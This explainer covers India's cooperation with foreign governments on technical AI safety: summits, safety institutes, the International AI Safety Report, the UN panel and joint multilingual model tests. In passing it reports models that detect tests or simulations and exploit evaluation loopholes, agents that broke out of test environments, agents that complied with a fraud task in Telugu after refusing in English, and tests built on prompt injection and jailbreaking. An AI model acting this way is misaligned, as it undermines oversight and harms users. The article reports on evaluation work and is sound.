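# India's Technical AI Safety Cooperation with Foreign Governments and Institutes

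## What governments do together on AI safety, and who acts for India

Technical AI safety cooperation is joint work between governments to assess AI systems, test them or make them safer. It includes scientific reports on what the most capable models can do, shared testing methods, technical standards, and software tools for testers in several countries. The term excludes trade, chip supply and general diplomacy about AI, although governments often announce all of them in the same communiqué. India joined the summit discussions on AI safety in November 2023. Its part in the technical work is harder to establish because testing a model, unlike signing a declaration, takes engineers, computing power and usually the consent of the company that built it.

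Much of this cooperation grew out of a series of summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. India and 28 other jurisdictions attended, according to *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build an international network of safety institutes. India was not among the ten, though it joined a wider ministerial statement. It then co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, a role the Indian IT ministry cited in LatestLY's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. The AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. Later hosts had dropped the word "safety"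 from the summit's title after Bletchley, and the ministry said the New Delhi meeting was about democratising AI to solve real-world problems.

### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and develops the science of testing them. In a typical test, evaluators give a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or responding to a request for dangerous instructions, and score what it does. The scientific work is to find out whether these scores predict how the model will behave once people are using it.

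The idea of AI safety institutes dates from the Bletchley summit, after which the UK set up the first one and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes the typical institute as a publicly funded body meant to give governments technical expertise and help them plan for risks. By June 2024, the UK institute had tested five models. Some institutes have since changed their names, including the UK's, which is now the AI Security Institute.

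AI safety institutes vary in legal and administrative form. The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standard-setting body. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, while the UK institute has no regulatory powers. India's unusual structure, described below, is therefore less of an obstacle to cooperation than it may look.

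### Why governments test models together

The most obvious reason for governments to work together is cost. Good evaluations need specialist staff and a lot of computing power, and a dozen governments building the same cyber-attack test from scratch would waste both. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, the purposes of the network that the Seoul signatories proposed include sharing testing resources, best practices and findings, and jointly monitoring AI harms and incidents.

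Joint work also makes results comparable. Two competent teams can reach different scores for the same model because they phrased the questions differently, allowed it different tools or graded the answers by different rules. If they run the same test together, they can trace the gap to its cause. Otherwise, a regulator in one country has little reason to rely on a result from another. Mohanty and Bharadwaj therefore treat "interoperable" frameworks, meaning methods that work together despite the institutes' differences, as a key measure of the network's success.

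Languages matter particularly for India because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or in a mixture of Hindi and English, and evaluators who do not speak the language will struggle to write the test or judge the answer. When the Indian government announced its own institute, it promised research on Indian datasets that would reflect the country's linguistic diversity (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). Test material of that kind would be useful to any foreign institute whose country's companies sell models in India.

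Testing also depends on access to developers' models. Before the Bletchley summit, companies briefed officials on the risks of their models, and at the summit the participating companies committed to independent testing. In practice, a company still decides how early and how thoroughly outsiders can test its models, unless the law requires it to give access. A government with no leading developer on its territory has less leverage. Partnering with an institute that has access can give it methods and some findings, but may not give it the model itself, since a developer's agreement with one government need not extend to that government's partners. Indian officials are aware of this problem. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, pointed to Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos model when he called for proper guardrails in October 2026, according to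 Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

### Five levels of cooperation

Governments that announce they will "cooperate on AI safety" can mean several things, including joint testing. A five-step scale distinguishes them.

| Level | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared principles | Endorse a common statement | The Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul ministerial statement (2024), both with India |
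| 2. Dialogue and exchange of information | Hold regular talks or keep a channel open between officials | The US–China channel on AI safety and incidents, agreed in September 2026 |
| 3. Joint research, reports or tools | Produce a piece of technical work together | The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| 4. Joint testing of models | Run the same tests on the same models and compare methods and results | The trial that members of the international network ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 model in November 2024 |
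| 5. Standing work between institutes | Commit two institutes to continuing work, such as staff exchange | The UK–Australia memorandum of May 2026 |

The levels of cooperation differ in how much a government must contribute and how easily an outsider can check that anything happened. Agreeing to shared principles requires little of a government, and the text is public. Mohanty and Bharadwaj took India's part in the Seoul statement as a sign of "political appetite" for a national institute, though a signature can't show much more than that.

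Dialogue is harder to check because officials rarely publish what they tell each other. During a state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on their channel and on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round set for November. Business Standard reported the agreement but not what the two sides have since exchanged. Shrivastava responded that India and other countries should take part in the consultations that produce AI safety rules, rather than leave them to the two leading powers.

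Joint reports and tools leave better evidence because they produce a document with named contributors or code that others can run. Joint testing should produce results, although institutes may withhold some for security reasons or at a developer's request. It also requires each participant to have people who can run an evaluation, so a country without a working institute will struggle to join on equal terms. Standing work is the deepest commitment on the scale, but countries need not move through the levels in order, and a good joint report can be worth more than an unused memorandum.

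The agreement between the UK and Australia illustrates both the content of level 5 and its limits. Ministers were due to sign it in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and it links the UK AI Security Institute with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The British announcement contains four elements:

- sharing information on the capabilities of frontier AI, including its use in cyber-attacks and in defence against them;
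- research into emerging risks;
- joint development of international best practice for testing and evaluating AI systems;
- staff exchanges between the two institutes.

The fourth, staff exchange, is weaker than the others. British officials wrote only that the partnership would "open the door" to exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) omits them and lists three aims: sharing information and testing practice; joint research on how to measure, test and manage risks; and support for the international network. Australian officials also noted that their institute was still "being established", so at signing the memorandum was a framework for standing work with one partner not yet fully in place. The same caution applies to any Indian agreement of this type, as does the encouraging fact that Australia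 could sign before its institute was finished.

### Who acts for India

India has no single office for AI safety cooperation. The Press Information Bureau's explainer *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) calls the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) the apex ministry for AI policy. In July 2025, MeitY appointed the committee that drafted the guidelines. Domestic policy is still changing. The guidelines recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate across government. By April 2026, a new AI Governance and Economic Group had been formed and was set to press for a unified legal framework for AI companies, according to Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). On 8 October 2026, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by early December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments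 in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

The Ministry of External Affairs represents India in diplomatic settings. Its minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, spoke for the country at the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). Separately, India's national security adviser and his counterparts have steered the bilateral technology initiatives with the United States (from January 2023) and the United Kingdom (from July 2024), which cover AI alongside semiconductors, telecoms and defence technology. A foreign safety institute looking for an Indian partner may therefore deal with a technology ministry, a foreign ministry or a security official, depending on which agreement it is working under.

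Money and projects come through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. A division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation runs it, under MeitY. The mission has seven pillars and a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), of which 44 per cent goes to computing capacity. The Safe & Trusted AI pillar receives ₹20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The allowance for overheads and contingency is five times larger. Safety research may also draw on other budget lines, especially computing, so India's total spending on it could be higher, but the pillar's allocation is a small budget for staffing international work.

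The pillar has so far funded 13 projects. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written reply to parliament, lists the first eight, which include work on making models forget training data, a toolkit for auditing algorithms and a risk-assessment framework for language models. Indian universities, companies and public bodies lead all eight. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more in October 2025, including Anvil, a tool for probing language models for security weaknesses, and a study of gender bias in models that give farming advice. Several of these could contribute to joint testing with other countries, although the government selected them for domestic purposes.

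The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the same pillar. Before its launch, Chaudhuri found Indian opinion divided. Supporters thought an institute set up on India's own terms could bring expertise into government and give developing countries a voice in global norms. Sceptics in industry and the ministries feared another layer of bureaucracy, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it. Chaudhuri suggested a physical location linked to existing research communities and kept clearly separate from regulation. In December 2024 an opposition member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the institute would advise or regulate and how the government would choose its members. The ministry answered neither question, but said it had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies on the design.

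Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to the Government of India's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). It follows a hub-and-spoke model in which the IndiaAI Mission is the hub and each partner institution sets up a "cell" to do its assigned technical work. The call for partners opened in May 2025 and closed in July. In it, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established" and gave it a mandate to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write India-specific frameworks, train people and prepare the country for next-generation systems. The mandate does not include work with foreign institutes, but in the February 2026 explainer the Press Information Bureau reported a recommendation that the government give the institute adequate resources, partly so that it could collaborate with international bodies.

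Official accounts of what exists today do not quite agree. A year after the minister announced the institute, that same explainer listed it among the new bodies the guidelines recommend establishing. A month later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. In October 2026, Shrivastava said in New Delhi that the mission intended to add to its 13 projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, in Business Standard's paraphrase. He helps run the programme that houses the institute, so his remark deserves more weight than a magazine summary, though the phrase could mean anything from legal registration to the appointment of a board. Most likely, India in late 2026 has an announced institute with a mandate, a design and related projects under way, but had not yet formally constituted it as of October. The title of a Hindustan Times opinion piece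 from the same month, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), is consistent with this.

Australia's example suggests that none of this prevents India from signing an agreement. But to carry one out, a foreign partner needs to know which cell will run a test, who may handle confidential access to a model, and what India will contribute. On India's contribution, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which hosts one of the 13 projects, said at the time of Shrivastava's remarks that India had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark".

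## India's part in the International AI Safety Report

India has had an adviser on the International AI Safety Report since the first version. The report covers general-purpose AI, systems that can handle many tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support it, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. The report brings together existing research on what these systems can do, their risks, and how developers and governments can reduce them, but it makes no policy recommendations.

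An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards. The second full edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

### Who writes the report and who decides

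The UK still handles most of the report's administration. It agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home for it (UK government, 2025). The British staff work in the AI Security Institute, and a smaller team works at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Since the secretariat collects the comments on each draft, India's adviser has been dealing with staff at a foreign safety institute, though those staff do editorial work on this project.

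Bengio chairs the report. Under the procedures for the interim and first full editions, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he appoints the writers and senior advisers and decides the scope, content and final wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the latest edition. More than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel. The writers take up comments "where appropriate".

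Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate one member, as can the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Members comment on drafts and attend meetings chaired by Bengio. The 2024 procedures require at least two meetings for each report. Members can also influence which topics the report covers. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope".

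Neither a nominee nor the government that nominated them can choose a writer or veto a passage. If the panel fails to agree, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text may have a differing view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's overview page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described this option in July 2025. The interim report has a section headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the two full editions list no such section, although a footnote could still record a dissent.

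Nominating an expert to the panel commits a government to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach, and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. India could therefore nominate an expert and still disagree with many of the report's findings.

### India's nominee

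India's nominee is Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. His name appears in the interim report, the January 2025 edition, and the UK government's July 2025 panel list for the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition itself lists only the nominating countries, including India, and refers readers to a website for the names, so the July list is the best evidence that Ravindran stayed on.

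| Edition | Experts involved | Panel member for India | Indian organisations among the named reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Ravindran | None |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | Ravindran | None |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | India listed as a nominator; Ravindran on the July 2025 list | NASSCOM and Digital Futures Lab |

Several other countries changed their nominee over the same period. The UK replaced one chief scientific adviser with another. Australia's first member was Bronwyn Fox, but by the 2026 edition it was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The United States had two successive nominees from its Department of Commerce and is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. India kept the same member, who could compare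 each draft with the previous one.

Indian involvement beyond Ravindran is limited. None of the three main editions lists a writer from an Indian institution. Vidushi Marda is listed as a senior adviser in all three, first under REAL ML and later under AI Collaborative, but the lists give affiliations and not nationalities, so the number of Indians who took part can't be determined from them. The two Indian reviewers in 2026, both new, were NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade association, and Digital Futures Lab, a research group. No leading Indian AI developer appears among the industry reviewers, which include LG and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

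India's choice of a professor was fairly common. Brazil and Chile also nominated university academics, and China's member is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The US nominated a Department of Commerce lawyer, Singapore a regulator from its media and communications authority, France its national coordinator for AI, and Japan a Sony executive. Hardly any countries sent staff from a safety institute. The closest case on the July 2025 list is the EU's Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European AI Office. India's lack of a working institute therefore put it at no disadvantage here.

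Ravindran is also closer to government than his university post suggests. He founded the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, and CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* lists him as chair of a task force on cybersecurity and AI for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and as a member of a central bank committee on AI in finance. He also chaired the committee that wrote the national AI guidelines. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) writes in its biography of him that he "represents India" on the Expert Advisory Panel. That fairly describes how he got there, but his formal role is to advise Bengio on the science. He could judge the technical chapters himself and already had several ways to take findings back to a ministry, though an official might have had an easier one.

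### A narrower report, and India's response

The 2026 edition covers less of what India has emphasised than its predecessors did. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had a chapter on bias and another on the "global AI R&D divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest. The interim report had similar sections. Neither subject has its own chapter in 2026, and no chapter deals with languages. Bengio explains in his foreword that after "extensive consultation" the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He wanted the report to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which covers broader ground.

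The findings still cover unequal access to AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate probably remains below 10 per cent. These figures describe who uses AI, but who can build it, the subject of the 2025 chapter on the R&D divide, matters more to a government that wants its own models.

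Vaishnaw, the IT minister, brought back the omitted themes in his foreword to the 2026 edition. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and he called for fair access to computing power and data. He also highlighted technical material on model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises in advance to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given capability. He described current risk management as immature and short of quantitative benchmarks.

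Vaishnaw's foreword is the clearest sign of support for the report from an Indian minister, although it partly reflects India's turn to host the summit, in New Delhi. A South Korean minister wrote a foreword for the interim report before the Seoul summit, and a French minister wrote one before the Paris summit.

Ravindran has been more critical. In a June 2026 Carnegie India podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026), he recommended Bengio's report as the AI safety paper everyone should read, "particularly the previous version", but added that he disagreed with many things in the current one. The transcript is machine-made, and he did not list his objections. The change of scope is a plausible reason, since he argued in the same conversation that opening with existential risk is the wrong way to frame AI for countries that need it for basic health care and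 education. His remark illustrates the panel's limits, since India's own nominee publicly disagreed with parts of an edition that India's minister had introduced.

Panel members are supposed to promote the report's findings in their own countries, but India's main policy document shows little sign of this. Ravindran's committee wrote that document, the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released through the Press Information Bureau in November 2025. The guidelines' 51 numbered references include a survey of AI researchers, a study by the research organisation RAND on preparing for loss-of-control incidents, and the American and Chinese action plans, but not the International AI Safety Report. The committee may still have used the report. The guidelines' risk categories include malicious use, systemic risks and loss of control, which all appear in the report's January 2025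 edition, but these terms are too common in the field to show where the committee got them.

The two documents also differ over how much evidence a government should wait for. The Indian committee wants a risk framework "based on empirical evidence of harm", and proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply it. Bengio and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. An incident database would soon fill with deepfakes and fraud, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because testing is meant to find that ability before an incident occurs. The committee does recommend human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control in sensitive sectors, so the disagreement is one of emphasis.

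### The UN scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Ravindran to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He was one of 40 members chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. He joined the panel days before the New Delhi summit, where he chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported that his UN term runs until 11 February 2029.

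Ravindran serves on the UN panel in a personal capacity, as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires of all members, so India has a national on the panel but no seat of its own. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members. Governments may put names forward, but members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Ravindran has more influence over the UN report than he had over the International AI Safety Report as a government's nominee, because the UN members write their report themselves. They publish on the basis of "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point.

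The UN panel's remit is also wider, covering the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, though it excludes military uses. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its first, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), says the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. It also says that the inputs and benefits of AI are uneven across regions and languages, and that most countries depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

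These findings are much closer to India's stated concerns than the 2026 Safety Report is, and Indian diplomats had pressed for that kind of balance. In June 2026, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni, told the General Assembly that risks should not become the panel's "sole focus" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He asked for equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI, and for strict adherence to the agreed mandate. The preliminary report came out the following month, too soon to credit his speech for its contents.

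The UN panel and the Safety Report draw on some of the same experts. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least three members besides Ravindran (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) have worked on editions of the report. This overlap is convenient for India because one person can follow both assessments.

India has had a well-documented advisory role in every edition of the Safety Report, which counts as level 3 work on the five-step scale. Anyone can read the finished report, but nominating a panel member lets India see drafts early and suggest corrections. The published lists do not show which changes, if any, came from Ravindran.

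Joint testing requires access to a model, a shared set of tests and a team to run them. A panel member needs none of these, so Ravindran's membership is not evidence that India has any of them. The 2026 edition reports that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Indian evaluators can learn about this problem from the report, but to practise catching it they would need to test actual models, preferably alongside institutes that have already tried.

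## India and the international network of safety institutes

Most joint government testing of AI models takes place through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. India is not one of the Network's ten members, but the Network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi, with the Canadian and Singaporean institutes handling those languages.

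### Members and aims

The Network grew out of the agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Chaudhuri wrote a few months later that some experts expected it to set global standards, while others thought it would at most produce norms for governments to consider when writing their own rules. A country could join without having signed the original agreement. Kenya became a founding member in November 2024, although, like India, it had signed only Seoul's wider ministerial statement.

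The network's founding meeting took place in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the members signed a mission statement and reviewed the results of a first joint test, and that research on AI-generated content received more than $11 million.

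The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They adopted the new name there, and the UK became the Network's coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's technology department, DSIT. British officials presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has more political aims. It takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards body that houses the institute.

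The San Diego talks led to a list of agreed practices, which the Network published in February 2026. Under these practices, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for faults and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, so a new member could still influence the answers. For example, the members had not agreed how openly to share methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

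The British and American membership lists from early 2026 both omit India. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) still reported ten member institutes, none of them Indian. The published lists have no category for observers. India may have sat in on individual meetings, but there is no public sign that it holds observer status.

### How a joint test works

The Network's two exercises in 2025 followed much the same procedure for their multilingual tests:

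1. The members choose the risks to study and collect test prompts, mostly from public benchmarks.
2. Institutes translate the prompts from English, usually by machine at first, and native speakers correct the result.
3. The lead institute puts the prompts to the chosen models. Singapore does this on Moonshot, its open-source testing software.
4. A separate AI model, known as the judge, marks each response.
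5. People who know the language mark the same responses, using a guide written by the lead institute.
6. The institutes calculate how often the models behaved acceptably and how often the judge disagreed with the human markers. Each institute then analyses its own languages, and the lead institute draws the findings together.

The comparison between judge models and human markers matters because human marking is slow. An institute can use a judge model to test thousands of responses quickly, but the resulting safety score means little unless the model is reliable in the language being tested.

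The members care more about improving this testing procedure than about ranking models. They disclosed which two models they tested in the multilingual exercise of February 2025, but not which results came from which model. In the agent exercise that July, they did not name the models.

### The three exercises

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the pilot just before the San Francisco meeting as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Korea AISI's notes list three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). These measure ability more than safety. The American team ran MMMLU in 14 languages and found that the model performed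 much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan and colleagues. The standard MMMLU set includes Hindi and Bengali, so the pilot probably covered two Indian languages.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The UK led a cybersecurity strand, and Singapore led the multilingual strand, which Vij, Chua and colleagues describe in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts from it.

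Human markers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. The judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages. It most often erred by accepting responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

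In the third exercise, the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber-attacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). For fraud and leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe giving two agents 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools such as email and payment services, in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page that contained a hidden malicious instruction.

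The agents did badly, with the larger one passing an average of 46 per cent of its tasks across languages and the smaller one 23 per cent. The pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer how they would behave in real use. The two judges' verdicts differed from those of the human markers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

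| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (multilingual strand) | Two unnamed agents (fraud and leaks) |
| Languages | 14 in the MMMLU test | 10, including English | 9, including English |
| Indian languages | Probably Hindi and Bengali | Telugu | Telugu and Hindi |
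| Who handled them | The US institute ran the test | Canada | Canada (Telugu), Singapore (Hindi) |

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by October 2026.

### Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute

For the Canadian institute's Telugu work in the second exercise, one native speaker corrected machine translations and marked the responses, with no second reviewer. Many prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu. One of the two models answered more than three-quarters of the prompts in English. Some Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question, so a good safety score in Telugu can mean that the model did not understand the request. In one case, a model garbled a student's name and school, then refused to reveal personal information about the resulting nonexistent person.

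For the agent tests, the Canadian team added a second annotator and found more serious problems. One task, written by the Kenyan institute, told the agent to pose as a customer service worker for Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, and send a customer a fraudulent link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The agents also had more technical failures in Telugu. In the tasks about sensitive information, the larger agent's technical failure rate rose from 1.3 per cent in English to about 14 per cent in Telugu, so weak safeguards explain only part of its lower pass rate.

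The Canadian team suggested screening Telugu prompts with a small filter model, which flagged 99 per cent of the fraud prompts and 96.5 per cent of the leakage prompts as harmful. But 50 of the 79 leakage tasks began with a harmless request from the user. If the team tested all 79, the filter would have flagged many harmless requests and could also block ordinary requests from Telugu speakers.

The agents' results in Hindi were closer to those in English. The Singaporean institute, which handled Hindi, measured a pass rate of about 37 per cent for the two agents together, three points below English. The gap is roughly nine tasks out of 312 in a single run, so it may be due to chance. One judge disagreed with the human markers on about a quarter of the Hindi tasks, and the other on about half.

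The judges' marks were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. Kenyan annotators worked on Kiswahili, so having a local institute does not by itself make the judges more accurate. The Canadian and Singaporean teams also caught plenty of errors without Indian help, but they could not easily supply test material based on Indian life. The Singaporean team adapted the Kenyan fraud tasks for Hindi by replacing M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service, with Airtel Money, and sometimes replaced international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that these were not always exact equivalents. An Indian institute could instead write tasks based on frauds that Indian banks and police already see, and recruit annotators for languages the Network has not yet tried.

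### The meeting in New Delhi

The Network planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to UK AISI, members intended to compare lessons, try their methods on real-world uses and agree on priorities for the next phase. It also planned to turn the San Diego principles into more detailed guidance later in the year. On 13 February, three days before the summit opened, NIST confirmed that discussions would continue there.

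Both statements describe plans. There is no known public account of what the members agreed in New Delhi, or of whether an Indian body joined them. The list of agreed practices came out of the December talks in San Diego, though its date can make it look like a result of the summit. As hosts, Indian officials had a good opportunity to meet the institutes' staff and may well have done so. But without a record of a shared test, document or commitment, the meeting can't count as Indian participation in the Network's technical work.

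### Should India join?

The Indian supporters of a safety institute whom Chaudhuri interviewed in 2024 wanted influence. They thought an Indian institute could be a bridge between richer and poorer countries, and that access to computing power deserved at least as much attention as risk. Chaudhuri expected the Network to shape global approaches to AI safety in some way. It has since begun to write down common practices, which strengthens the case for joining the work before they are finalised. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) similarly urges India to shape AI safety now and set an example for emerging economies, but it concerns Indian legislation, not membership of the Network.

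A second reason to join is that India would learn early how the newest systems fail. After agents broke out of their testing environments in several incidents in the summer of 2026, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent system checks and tiered rules on access. B. Ravindran is India's nominee to the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. The proposals concern domestic policy, but Indian evaluators would need methods for these checks, and the Network's members are developing such methods.

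Early knowledge of the Network's work would be a limited benefit, because the Network publishes its reports and Singapore has put the test material from the second exercise online, so Indian researchers can already use both. Outsiders do miss the discussions before publication, including sessions with AI companies like those in San Diego. Membership would not necessarily give India access to restricted models, since every model the Network has named in these exercises was already available to download.

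Concern about bureaucracy is one reason to stay out of the Network. Chaudhuri attributed much of the scepticism in Indian industry and government to a belief that safety institutes make rules. That is a weak objection to this Network, because its agreed practices concern how to run and report a test. Members can also decline to take part in an exercise, as the United States did with the third while remaining a member.

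India's priorities overlap with the Network's, though some think they differ. *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that experts called in October 2026 for India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyber-attacks and other AI risks instead of a copy of an American pact. The Network's July 2025 exercise also dealt with cyber-attacks, along with fraud and data leaks, and the Kenyan institute used it to test a mobile-money scam from its own region. India could do the same with UPI fraud while writing its own domestic rules.

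Capacity is a more serious problem, since India had not formally constituted its institute as of October 2026. A member needs someone who can receive test data, answer for the quality of translations and commit staff for several months. The minimum requirements are modest, however. In the second exercise, one native speaker did the Telugu marking, and about four Kenyan staff are credited on each of the 2025 reports. Australian researchers ran tests in both 2025 exercises before their country's safety institute was fully in place. The Network also accepts offices other than safety institutes if they have a government mandate, so India could nominate one of its existing research centres.

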